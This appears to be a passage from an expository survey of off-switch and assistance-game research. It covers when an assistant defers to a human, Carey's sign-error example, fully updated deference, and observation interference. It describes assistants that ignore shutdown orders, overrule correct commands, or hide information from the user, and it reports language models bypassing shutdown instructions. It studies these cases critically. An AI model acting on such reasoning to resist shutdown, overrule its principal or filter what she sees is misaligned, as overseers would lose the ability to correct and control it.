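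A designer could make the assistant defer regardless of these numbers. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this by rewarding the assistant for waiting and giving that reward more weight than the task, so the assistant waits however often the human is wrong. But waiting doesn't by itself make the human better off. Nayebi's proof that she benefits requires *vigilance*, meaning that she requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse in expectation. In the folder case, vigilance makes *r*₋ equal to 1, so proposing is worth 8*r*₊, which is never negative. This guarantee is modest, because a vigilant Alice who allowed fewer than half of the harmless deletions would have been better off, on average, with an assistant that deleted the folder without asking.

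Benavoli and colleagues' objection to an "anti-rational" human, who minimises her own utility, matters most when accuracy is very low. If Alice is always wrong, her answers are as informative as if she were always right, and an assistant free to do the opposite of what she says earns the full 8. If her mistakes come from random noise instead, her answers are at worst as uninformative as a coin toss. The first model fits Alice if she has misread "keep" as "delete", and the second fits her if she is tired. The first model also depends on there being only two options, because with three, someone who misses the best option won't necessarily pick the worst.

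### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a *noisily rational* human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The parameter β measures how error-prone the human is. She is always right when β is zero and right half the time when it is infinite. With β = 1, she wrongly refuses about 27% of actions worth 1, but less than 1% of actions worth 5.

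Their second theorem gives the incentive to defer to a human who makes mistakes, for an assistant whose belief about U is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(correction)

A *correction* is a decision by the human that differs from what the assistant would have done alone. If μ is positive, the assistant would have acted, so a correction means stopping it. The second term is the loss the assistant would expect if those corrections came at random. In the first term, π′ is the slope of π, and its average measures how steeply the human's approval rises as the action gets better. The theorem multiplies this average by σ² because the human's judgement is more useful to an assistant that knows less.

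The proof starts from the identity used earlier to compare Alice with a random event, E[π(U)U] = E[π(U)] · E[U] + Cov(π(U), U). When U is normally distributed, the covariance equals σ² · E[π′(U)], a result known as Stein's lemma. It remains to subtract the assistant's best payoff alone:

- If μ is positive, that payoff is μ, and μE[π] − μ = −μ(1 − E[π]). The bracket is the probability that she stops the action.
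- If μ is negative, that payoff is 0, which leaves −|μ|E[π]. Here E[π] is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, which is the correction in this case.

The paper's proof sketch assigns these two cases the wrong way round, but the theorem is correct. It holds for any smooth π, so it also covers an Alice who estimates U with a normally distributed error and allows the action if her estimate is positive. Benavoli and colleagues add separate noise of this kind to her judgement of each option, and a standard deviation of 0.5 on each gives 0.71 for the comparison. With μ = σ = 1, the terms are:

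| Standard deviation of her error | First term | Second term | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 0.159 | 0.083 |
| 0.71 | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.240 | −0.020 |

Her errors hardly reduce the first term. Most of the damage comes from extra corrections, since she stops 24% of actions in the last row when only 16% are bad. Deferring stops being worthwhile at an error of about 0.88. An assistant with slightly more doubt about U would still defer in the last row, because raising σ to 1.1 makes Δ positive again, at about 0.008. If μ is zero, the second term disappears, so deferring is worthwhile however noisy she is, as long as she is at all more likely to approve actions of higher value.

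A toddler alone in a self-driving car on the way to preschool is the other extreme. The car has little doubt that it should drive there safely, so σ is small. The toddler's presses of the off switch are almost unrelated to danger, so the average slope is close to zero. If the toddler would press the switch half the time, Δ is about −|μ|/2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that it would be irresponsible to show the child "a big red off switch". They add that the argument concerns limited reasoning and wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. However, the argument also covers any adult whom the car wrongly believes to reason like a toddler.

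Theorem 2 also shows a gap in the more general analysis. Wängberg and colleagues' five numbers are enough only if the human's mistakes are unrelated to the size of the gain or loss, not for every human policy that depends on U, as they claim. With an error of 0.71, Alice allows about 89% of good actions and stops about 73% of bad ones. The five-number formula gives a Δ of −0.056 for those rates, but the true value is 0.026. The formula gets the sign wrong because it treats her mistakes as average in size, when most of them involve actions whose value is close to zero.

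A yes-or-no reply also leaves out part of what she knows. In the last row of the table, even an advisory "no" is useless, because the actions she refuses are still worth 0.08 on average. If she reports her estimate of U instead, the assistant can average it with its own expectation of 1 and act unless her estimate is below −1, so only a strong objection stops it. Asking is then worth 0.025.

Or Alice might say that she can't tell which option is better. Benavoli and colleagues model a human who reports a tie whenever two values are too close for her to tell apart. Their robot evaluates the ties once as if the action went ahead and once as if it didn't, with a small penalty for her indecision. Under a strict criterion, it defers only if deferring wins in both evaluations, while a lenient criterion requires only one. How often the robot consults an indecisive human therefore depends on which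 criterion the designer chooses.

### Harder questions, worse answers

The noisily rational model implies that Alice is most reliable when the stakes are highest. That is doubtful if important decisions are also complicated. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, tested how trade-offs affect choices between options such as phone plans, where a lower monthly fee may come with more expensive data. When one option was better in nearly every respect, people contradicted their earlier choice in about 5% of repeated problems. When the trade-offs were hardest, they did so more than four times as often. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for the difference in value between the options, so close calls alone don't explain it.

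If each choice has an independent chance of being wrong, contradictions in 5% of repeated problems imply an accuracy of about 97%, and contradictions in 20% imply about 89%. Both figures exceed the 67% required for the first folder but fall short of the 98.8% required for the hotel. A mistake that someone makes the same way both times produces no contradiction, so true accuracy may be lower.

If a human is less accurate about complex decisions, the assistant can have an incentive to consult her on trivial ones and bypass her on important ones. Suppose that Alice is 97% accurate about a small folder with payoffs of 1 and −2, but only 60% accurate about a large archive with payoffs of 10 and −20. As before, there is a 20% chance that she needs each one. If her answers are binding, Δ is 0.36 for the folder and −0.8 for the archive, so the assistant would consult her about deleting the folder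 but not the archive.

### Mistakes that repeat

The assistant can reduce random mistakes by asking again. If Alice is right 60% of the time and each reply is independent, the majority of five replies is right 68% of the time, just enough for the first folder. But if she is wrong because she has forgotten that a current project uses the folder, she will give the same wrong answer five times. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, draws this distinction between random and systematic errors for *debate*, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. A systematic error requires different questions. For instance, the assistant could ask Alice which projects are open and check for itself whether they use the folder.

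The same post points out that an error rate means little unless we know which questions it covers. Suppose Alice would misjudge 10 of her 1,000 folders, so she is 99% accurate overall. Her assistant handles the 950 easy ones alone and asks her about the other 50. If all 10 of her mistakes are among those 50, she is only 80% accurate on the questions she receives. An assistant that assumed she was 99% accurate on them would defer too readily, and might do so because it had chosen its questions well.

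Her mistakes may also coincide with the assistant's. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and let them consult GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. They chose the questions so that the model answered exactly three-quarters correctly. People were right 55% of the time before consulting it and 71% afterwards, still below the model's 75%. They reached the right answer in only 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong. Across all questions, they corrected the model's mistakes about 9% of the time and rejected its correct answers about 13% of the time.

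If Alice's mistakes were unrelated to the assistant's, an accuracy of 71% would give a Δ of about 0.5, which is enough for the first folder. If she instead behaved like the people in this experiment, who accepted about 82% of the model's right answers and caught 38% of its wrong ones, Δ would be only about 0.1. The participants weren't experts and the model is old, so the exact rates won't carry over to Alice. But a person who knows that an assistant is usually right has a reason to trust it, and that trust does the most harm when her veto matters.

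Training may strengthen the overlap. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine plans to have AI agents do safety research, much of which consists of "fuzzy" tasks with no clear criteria, where human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. The reviewers' accuracy, if measured before such training, would then overstate how many of the remaining mistakes they could find.

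A common response is to break a hard judgement into easier ones. Suppose five simple questions together settle whether Alice's archive is safe to delete, and she answers each with 97% accuracy. If her mistakes are independent, she gets all five right 86% of the time, compared with 60% for the single hard question. That would raise the archive's Δ from −0.8 to about 2.3. Bowkis and colleagues warn that experts may disagree on some of the smaller questions too, and say it is still unclear how much easier the pieces of real safety research would be to judge. If each of the five questions were as hard as the original, Alice would get them all right only 8% of the time.

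## When will an assistant overrule a human who is present and answering?

Alice's assistant may disobey her even when she is at her desk, replies at once and is nearly always right. A working off switch would leave it no choice, but most instructions to a machine don't force it to comply. The machine receives the order and its own software then selects the action, so her order is advisory even if she meant it as a command.

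Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, model this situation as a *supervision POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that can't see everything relevant to its decision. Here, the robot can't see the human's goal. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot can then take that action or any other. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the action's features and the weight the human gives each one. Only the human knows the weights. She is noisily rational, which means she orders better actions more often than worse ones. For most of the paper, earlier actions don't affect later rounds, but the weights stay the same and the robot can keep learning them.

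*Obedience* here means the probability that the robot follows the order. The *autonomy advantage* is the expected reward from the robot's own choice minus the expected reward from following the order. If the robot's beliefs are correct and it maximises expected reward, this advantage is never negative, because following the order is always one of its options.

Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she never errs, her latest order is the best available action under every goal the robot still considers possible, so the robot can't expect to gain by disobeying. If she sometimes errs at random, a robot that observes enough of her orders will learn her goal, as long as it gave that goal some probability at the start. From then on it picks the best action every time and disobeys her whenever she orders anything else.

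This condition is stricter than the accuracy threshold for a single folder, where the assistant followed Alice's advice if she was right more than two-thirds of the time, because the assistant now learns from her earlier orders. Suppose Alice sends her assistant a batch of old drafts every week, with an order to keep or delete them. She has one fixed preference about drafts, the assistant starts with no idea what it is, and her mistakes are independent. Handling a batch as she really wants is worth 1, and doing the opposite is worth −1. The assistant does best by following the majority of her orders so far, including the newest. After two orders to delete, it will delete the third batch even if she says to keep it.

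| | Alice is right 90% of the time | Alice is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Value of obeying an order | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Autonomy advantage at the third order | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Autonomy advantage at the seventh order | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Autonomy advantage in the long run | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance of disobeying the third order | 9% | 24% |
| Chance of disobeying in the long run | 10% | 40% |

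The assistant gains more in the long run by disobeying the less reliable Alice, but it takes longer to learn what she wants. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features. The robot's advantage grew with experience while its obedience fell, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. An obedience test in an assistant's first week could therefore overstate how obedient it will be a year later.

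The gain depends on mistakes being random. If Alice makes the same mistake every time, the assistant will learn the mistake as her preference and overrule her if she ever gets it right.

A person can give inconsistent orders without making a mistake. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a person who must choose between two options she can't compare. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and they prove that she will then look irrational to a robot that assumes she has a complete ranking. An assistant that made this assumption would see a reason to overrule her, even though she had done nothing wrong.

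### When the assistant has the wrong model

So far, the assistant's model has been able to describe everything Alice cares about. Suppose instead that she orders the deletion of 80% of her old folders and keeps the 20% that belong to current clients. She is right every time, and the payoffs are the usual 10 and −20. The assistant's model includes a folder's age but not its client, so the assistant can't tell these folders apart. Its best explanation is that Alice wants old folders gone and gives the wrong order a fifth of the time. It therefore deletes them all, for an average value of 4 per folder, when obeying her would have averaged 8.

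Milli and colleagues tested this kind of gap by removing features from the robot's model. The robot became less obedient than it should have been, and in some cases it would have done better by following every order. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than it would have been with the true model, but it still earned more reward than a blindly obedient robot. With more features, the robot can make sense of more orders, so it dismisses fewer as mistakes. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards including too many features.

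Misjudging the human's error rate affects some robots but not others. The robots in these simulations used a *maximum likelihood estimate*, the set of weights that makes the human's orders most probable. If such a robot misjudges how noisy she is, it multiplies all its weights by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The theoretically optimal robot also uses its starting belief, so the same mistake can make it give her orders too much or too little influence. If Alice needs the folder 20% of the time, an assistant that thinks she is right 60% of the time will delete it whatever she says. If she is actually right 90% of the time, following her advice would be worth 6.8, compared with 4 for always deleting the folder.

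A robot that uses the simpler estimate will also obey the human's first order as long as some set of weights in its model would make that order the best choice. Some orders don't meet this condition. Suppose an assistant can clear 0, 4 or 10 gigabytes, and its model of Alice's preferences includes only disk space. Clearing 10 is best if she wants more space, and clearing none is best if she would rather keep her files, so no preference about space makes 4 the single best choice. If she orders the assistant to clear 4 because those are the only files she can spare, it will do something else.

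Milli and colleagues turn this property into a test for missing features. Their robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to obey. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing features, and it obeys every later order. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

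The test would catch the gap in the disk-space model but not the missing clients. An order to delete a folder makes sense if Alice dislikes old folders, and an order to keep one makes sense if she likes them. Because each order looks reasonable on its own, the assistant passes the test and then starts overruling her.

An assistant can also respond to an order it can't explain by learning less from it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes that a robot should estimate, as it works, how well its model can explain each human correction. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) gives the example of a robot that carries a coffee mug and considers only its distance from the table. When a person pushes the robot's arm to keep the mug upright, an ordinary learner draws false conclusions about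 distance, and its movements start to oscillate. A robot that learns less from the push because its model explains it poorly avoids most of these errors, though it still doesn't learn to keep the mug upright. This is a sensible way to protect what the robot has already learned, but a poor way to treat an order to stop, because a robot that learns little from the order will carry on much as before.

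The assistant can also be wrong about how people choose their actions, as the literal-minded robot is in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game. Placing a block at the side is the only good move for one shape and one of two equally good moves for the other, so the robot treats the move as only 2-to-1 evidence for the first shape. If the robot initially gives the correct shape probability *b*, the move can raise this to at most 2*b*/(1 + *b*), which is still below one-half when *b* is less than one-third.

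Milli and colleagues think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but they advise designers to make robots "err on the side of obedience" until models of people improve.

What the assistant can do when it disobeys also matters. A guide dog that refuses to step into traffic overrules a handler who is present and giving clear commands, as the handler wants it to. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this case with a follower that can refuse an action but can't substitute its own. The two players have different payoffs, so this isn't an assistance game. The follower gains 1 for blocking a harmful action and loses 1 for blocking a harmless one. Under optimal play, the pair reaches the goal if it can do so safely. Otherwise they end up in a "safety trap", where the follower blocks harmful commands forever and the pair never reaches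 the goal. Being stuck is a loss, but an assistant that goes ahead after an order to stop can cause a much larger one.

### Carey's sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of this more dangerous kind. The human's goal θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only she knows which. A safe action is always worth 1 to her, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The assistant's code has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it calculate 2 + 52θ instead. The assistant's calculations don't allow for this error.

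A faulty assistant values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders. Carey then adds an off switch that she can use after the assistant has started but before any harm occurs. Shutting down is worth 0, which is less than either value, so the faulty assistant ignores her.

The disaster happens when θ is 1 and the code is faulty, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. A loss of 50 in 5% of cases lowers the average by 2.5. Nothing the human does in the other cases can make up for that, because none of them is worth more than 2.

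Carey compares this assistant with one hard-coded to obey a shutdown order. The human can now order the safe action and shut the assistant down if it starts the risky one anyway. This strategy earns her 1 when the code is correct and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. She can do better by using what she knows about θ to allow the risky action when it is good for her. The table below gives her best results with each assistant.

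| Case | Probability | Assistant decides whether to shut down | Shutdown is hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action is good | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Risky action is bad, code is correct | 45% | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action is bad, code is faulty | 5% | −50 | 0 |
| Average | | −1.05 | 1.45 |

The faulty assistant is uncertain about θ and knows that the human isn't. Her order can change its probability that θ is 1, but the risky action looks better to it than the alternatives at either value of θ, so no order could change its choice. Theorem 1 gives it no strict reason to defer, because it has ruled out that the action could be bad for her.

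Carey's assistant assumes that the human occasionally picks an action at random, less than 1% of the time. Since shutting down is never the best action in its model, it treats an order to shut down as one of these random choices, when the order should have revealed the assistant's own fault.

The theorem of Milli and colleagues doesn't help, because it assumes that the assistant's beliefs about θ are correct given the evidence. Carey also describes an error that their ten-order test would miss. Suppose a robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one. The robot predicts the human's orders perfectly during the test, then does the wrong thing forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot never shuts down.

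Hard-coding also has limits. If the faulty assistant can reach the risky outcome by a route that avoids the off switch, it will take that route, and the average is negative again. A large reward for shutting down makes the assistant shut down even when its code is correct, so it does no useful work. A reward exactly equal to what it expects from carrying on removes the motive to avoid the switch only if avoiding it leaves the assistant worse off. If avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit, the assistant will avoid it.

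Any safety method can fail if programmers implement it wrongly, but methods differ in how much has to be right. The off-switch theorem protects the human only if the assistant has a sound starting belief, reward function and list of actions. Carey argues that people want a shutdown button precisely for cases in which some of these are wrong, and therefore recommends that shutdown depend on one small component whose code engineers can verify. MIRI, which supported the research, repeated this conclusion when announcing it.

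Existing AI systems sometimes ignore such orders too. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and others in which language models were warned that they would be shut down before finishing a series of tasks. Some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes rewrote or bypassed the shutdown instructions and kept working. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which developers usually intend to take priority over a user's messages. The experiments show that a clear order doesn't guarantee shutdown, but they don't test Carey's explanation, because these models don't calculate the value of a human's information as an assistance game requires.

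### Fully updated deference

An assistant with no bugs could also stop deferring because of what it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell.

In the blog's example, an AI thinks humans want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, which leaves two equally likely goals. If it picks one, it expects to achieve half of what is possible. If it shuts down, the humans will pursue their real goal themselves. Shutting down is better if they would achieve more than half of what is possible. With a hundred equally likely goals instead of two, that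 threshold would fall to 1%.

Yudkowsky objects that this comparison leaves out an option. The AI can refuse to shut down, find out which goal is right, and then pursue it. Suppose perfect success is worth 100, a guess is worth 50, and humans working alone would achieve 70. If finding out reduces the value by 5, staying on is worth 95. The AI benefits from the human's information but can get it without giving her control. In the blog's version, the AI asks the humans for their favourite colour and no longer needs them once they have answered.

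Suppose the assistant has read everything Alice has written about her files and still thinks there is a 20% chance that she needs the folder. It also believes that she has nothing more to tell it. In its model, her decision is then unrelated to the folder's value. If she would stop one deletion in five, Δ is −0.8, as it was for the random event.

An assistant doesn't have to be certain of its goal to overrule a human. Russell objected that absolute and incorrect certainty "should never happen" in an AI that starts with a reasonable belief and revises it properly. Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, even if it still has doubts. From then on, it treats the average of the goals it considers possible as a fixed objective. Because it can foresee this point, it has a reason to avoid being shut down while it is still learning.

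The main reply is that none of this is harmful if the assistant's beliefs are right. If Alice really has nothing to add, obeying her veto would on average make her worse off. Russell adds that small errors may not matter much. If an AI pursues a goal that gives people 99.9% of what the true goal would have given them, they are probably still far better off than on their own. Staying on just to keep observing is itself an action, so an AI should propose it to the human unless it is sure that she would allow it.

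Yudkowsky answers that nobody knows how to write a learning rule that ends up near the right goal. He thinks any rule that people can currently state would settle on an average so far from human values that maximising it would destroy them. People would never need to switch off an AI that learned by a perfect rule, but if the rule contained one mistake, the AI wouldn't let them fix it.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement seems to come down to whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nobody can correct. The simpler cases suggest that it could. Alice's assistant treated correct orders as mistakes because of one missing feature, and Carey's ignored the off switch because of one wrong sign. Russell's 99.9% measures error by how much value people lose, and a model that is right in nearly every detail can still lose a great deal, as when leaving out clients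 halved the value of the folder clean-up.

Uncertainty is still useful under Yudkowsky's argument. An assistant that has much to learn from Alice has a good reason to listen to her, and today's assistants may be a long way from learning everything she could teach them. Shutting down may also be worth almost as much as staying on if people would repair the assistant and restart it, because they would get a capable machine back instead of having to work alone. But an assistant that is wrongly confident in its goal would expect the repair to make it worse.

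### A hundred chances to find something better

A small game shows how the prospect of learning more can lead an assistant to disobey an order to stop, even when the human is perfectly rational. In each of 100 rounds, the assistant can carry out action A, worth −1, or action B, worth 1, though at first it doesn't know either value. It can also do nothing, or propose an action, without penalty, and let the human reply "go ahead" or "off". Since "off" is only a message, the assistant decides whether to obey it.

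Suppose a game has 100 rounds. In the first, the assistant proposes action A, and the human says "off". The assistant correctly concludes that A is bad. In a one-round game, it would have no reason to stay on, but here 99 rounds remain, and another action, B, might be good. If the assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that B is worth 1 per round, staying on to propose it has an expected value of 0.1 × 99 = 9.9, since the human will refuse B if it is bad and nothing will be lost. Shutting down is worth zero, so the assistant ignores the order. It would do the same if the chance were only 1%, because staying on would still be worth 0.99.

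This is mild disobedience, because the assistant drops A once the human rejects it. It waits for the next round and proposes something else, which in this game is what she would want. But it has still refused to turn off, and its reason would be the same if she had meant the order seriously.

Giving her a third reply, "wait", fixes this. It means that the assistant should drop this action but stay on. A rational human will say "wait" if B is good and "off" only if nothing the assistant could do is worthwhile. The assistant can then infer from "off" that it has nothing to gain by continuing, so it has no reason to disobey. Letting Alice cancel a deletion without shutting her assistant down helped for the same reason.

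However, this again depends on the human not making mistakes. Suppose B is equally likely to be good or bad, and she always says "off" when it is bad. When B is good, she should say "wait", but 2% of the time she says "off" by mistake. After hearing "off", the assistant calculates that B has a 0.02 / 1.02, or about 2%, chance of being good. If the assistant trusts her to judge B correctly once it proposes B, staying on is worth about 0.0196 × 99 = 1.9, so it ignores her.

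Penalizing further questions would help only up to a point. If proposing B reduced the payoff by 1, the assistant would obey "off" as long as the human's error rate was below about 1%. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the limit would be about 0.1%. The more work an assistant expects to do, the lower the human's error rate must be for the assistant to treat "off" as final.

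## What changes when the human sees less than the assistant or can be misled?

Even if Alice answers every question immediately and reasons flawlessly, she may decide wrongly because her information is incomplete or misleading. The assistant may know something she doesn't, word its question so that she is likely to say yes, or deliberately deceive her. Somebody else may also deceive her or answer in her place. The models mostly cover missing facts, which are enough on their own to make Theorem 1 fail.

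### The file-deletion game

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, the state of the world is random, and the human and the assistant each observe only part of it. They then make the same moves as in the original off-switch game. Asking the human carries no penalty, and both players know the probabilities. The human is perfectly rational, but this now means that she makes the best decision given what she knows, whereas in Theorem 1 she always knew whether the action was good.

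In the main example, the human (Alice, say) wants to delete some files, and her assistant writes a program to do it. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The program is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the program is worth 0, and running it is worth:

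| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the program fails harmlessly) | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks, but can't tell Alice which kind of code it has written. If she has version 1.0, running the program is worth 3 or −5, an average of −1, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth −1 or 5, an average of 2, so she approves. The payoffs in the four cells are then 0, 0, −1 and 5, an average of 1.

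Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, while Alice follows the same rule as before. The legacy column yields 3 and −1 and the modern column yields 0 and 5, so the average rises to 7/4. No other pair of strategies gives a higher average.

The assistant avoids asking about legacy code because Alice would get both cases wrong. She would refuse it on version 1.0, where it is worth 3, and approve it on version 2.0, where it loses 1. Asking about legacy code is worth −0.5 and running it at once is worth 1, so Δ is −1.5. With modern code she is right both times, and Δ is 2.5. She reasons perfectly throughout, but her approval of legacy code is negatively correlated with its value, so her veto is worse than a random one.

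### When the assistant can always defer

The assistant can leave every decision to the human without loss if its observations are *redundant*, meaning they add nothing to what she already knows about the state. Even if neither Alice nor her assistant knows whether a client will ask for an old file next year, the assistant can safely leave the file to Alice if she knows everything it knows. The original off-switch game is a special case of this result. The result also holds in reverse, so an assistant that knows everything the human knows never needs to ask.

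Communication can bring about either condition. If the assistant can tell Alice which kind of code it wrote, she can make every decision correctly, and the average shared payoff is 2. The average is the same if she can tell the assistant which version she has, because it can then make every decision correctly. Alice keeps control only in the first arrangement. Carey's sign error is a good reason to prefer that one, because a faulty assistant that has all the facts can still misuse them.

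### Better information, fewer questions

Giving the human more facts does not always make the assistant defer more. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* proves this using a variant with three versions of the operating system and two types of code, where all six combinations are equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

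At first, Alice can see only whether her version number starts with 1 or 2. Running the program on a version that starts with 1 is worth −0.75 on average, so she refuses, but she approves it on version 2.0. The assistant does best by asking about both types of code, which gives an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Then she learns to read the full version number. Under the best plan, she now also approves on version 1.1, because type B code is worth 3 there. Her new rule is right for type B in every row, and the total for that column rises from 3 to 6. For type A, the rule is wrong on both older versions, since she refuses a gain of 1 and approves a loss of 2. Asking about type A would now yield a total of 1, while running it without asking yields 2, so the assistant stops asking about it. The average payoff is (2 + 6)/6 = 4/3.

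Alice is better off by a third, but the assistant asks her half as often and does more harm. Programs that would cause a loss never ran before, but now one runs in a sixth of cases. Someone who judged the system by how often it asked or did damage would conclude that the extra information had made it worse.

Taking information away from the assistant can have the same effect. In another example, an assistant offers to fix bugs for someone who may be a novice or an expert. Its fixes always help a novice but help an expert only if there are many bugs. If the assistant can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks when there are few or some. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few, and the average payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

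In both examples, new information changes which combinations of facts the pair can act on, and the best available set may require more or fewer questions. Being able to send more messages can also change how often the assistant defers. With one message for every possible observation, the assistant can always defer. With fewer messages than that, adding one can make it defer less, although the pair's best payoff never falls. In the published example of this result, a strategy that always defers earns just as much as the one that defers less. Raising one of the example's twelve payoffs by half breaks this tie, so the result holds.

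These examples disprove simple rules such as "tell the human more and the assistant will defer more", but the paper leaves open how often such cases arise in practice. It also argues that people may have reason to mind an assistant avoiding shutdown even when this maximises the human's payoff in the model. That payoff may be only the closest approximation to what people want, so maximising it could still neglect something they value.

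### When fewer facts lead to better decisions

If Alice knows that her assistant asks only about type B code, she can also infer from a request that the code is type B. Many people wouldn't draw that inference, so the paper also considers a human who ignores the assistant's choice to ask. With such a human, extra information can lower the payoff. In this example, she sees the row, the assistant sees the column, and all six cells are equally likely.

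| | Assistant sees A | Assistant sees B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Case 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Case 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she can distinguish all three cases, she approves only case 1, because case 2 is worth −0.5 on average. The pair earns 2/6, or 1/3. If she can tell only whether it is case 3, she approves the other two, which together average 0.25. The assistant then asks when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, and the pair earns 3/6, or 1/2. An assistant that could choose what she sees would hide the difference between cases 1 and 2.

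Hiding the fact makes up for the human's failure to interpret the assistant's request. If she understood that the assistant asks only when it sees A, she could have all the facts and still earn 1/2.

### Observation interference

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines when an assistant that shares the human's payoff would restrict what the human sees. It calls an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it, but not the reverse.

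They find that an assistant may interfere with what the user sees to pass on something it knows. In their example, a user asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics chips. Some versions won't work with the user's other software, and only the assistant knows which. It can't send a message, but it can remove the incompatible versions from the list. If one version in four is compatible, a user choosing at random succeeds 25% of the time with the full list and every time with the filtered one.

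Whether the user has lost information depends on what they know about the assistant. A shorter list is less informative to someone who knows nothing about its policy, but someone who knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions can tell which ones are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that, if interference is judged by what a user who knows the whole policy can infer, there is always an optimal pair of strategies without it. The assistant also has no need to remove anything if explaining the problem has no downside. Emmons and colleagues still expect the incentive to remove versions to matter in practice, because explanations take time and people and assistants may misunderstand each other.

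An assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers for a job, both built around ordinary processors. The user weakly prefers one make of processor and has a strong preference for or against machines built around graphics chips, but the assistant doesn't know which. The assistant can make one computer look like a graphics machine, watch which the user picks, and use what it learns in later jobs. Unlike the filtered list, this counts as interference even when judged by the whole policy. The incentive disappears if the user and assistant can talk freely, or if the user is willing to pick a machine as a coded signal instead of taking the better one.

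Finally, the human may make mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0 and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual shows which setting is right and how much it is worth, while a short summary shows only which is right. The user is noisily rational, with β = 1. After reading the summary, the user compares an expected value of 4 with 0 and picks correctly 98% of the time, for an average value of 3.93. After reading the manual, the user is nearly always right when the difference is 7 but only 73% of the time when it is 1, for an average value of 3.86, so the assistant gives the user the summary.

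The summary's advantage is small and depends on the numbers. If the user were more error-prone, with each difference in value having only a quarter as much influence on the choice, the manual would be worth 3.26 and the summary 2.92, because knowing that 7 is at stake would then prevent more serious mistakes. The calculation also leaves out the difficulty of reading long documents, which is the most obvious reason to prefer a summary.

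Emmons and colleagues call all this "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. That distinction is reasonable for the filtered list but less convincing for the choice of computers, since users who didn't know the policy would think they were being offered a machine that doesn't exist.

### Hiding things because of a wrong model

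An assistant that interferes for the human's benefit has to be right about the facts and about the human. Emmons and colleagues simulated a game that shows how much this matters. A human chooses one of five products, each worth the sum of two attributes drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees the first attribute of each product, and the assistant sees the second attribute of two of them. The assistant can hide products before the human chooses.

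When the simulated human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, in effect making the choice itself. When the human was more reliable, hiding a few products passed on useful information, but hiding too many wasted what the human knew. If the assistant saw none of the second attributes, hiding products did only harm.

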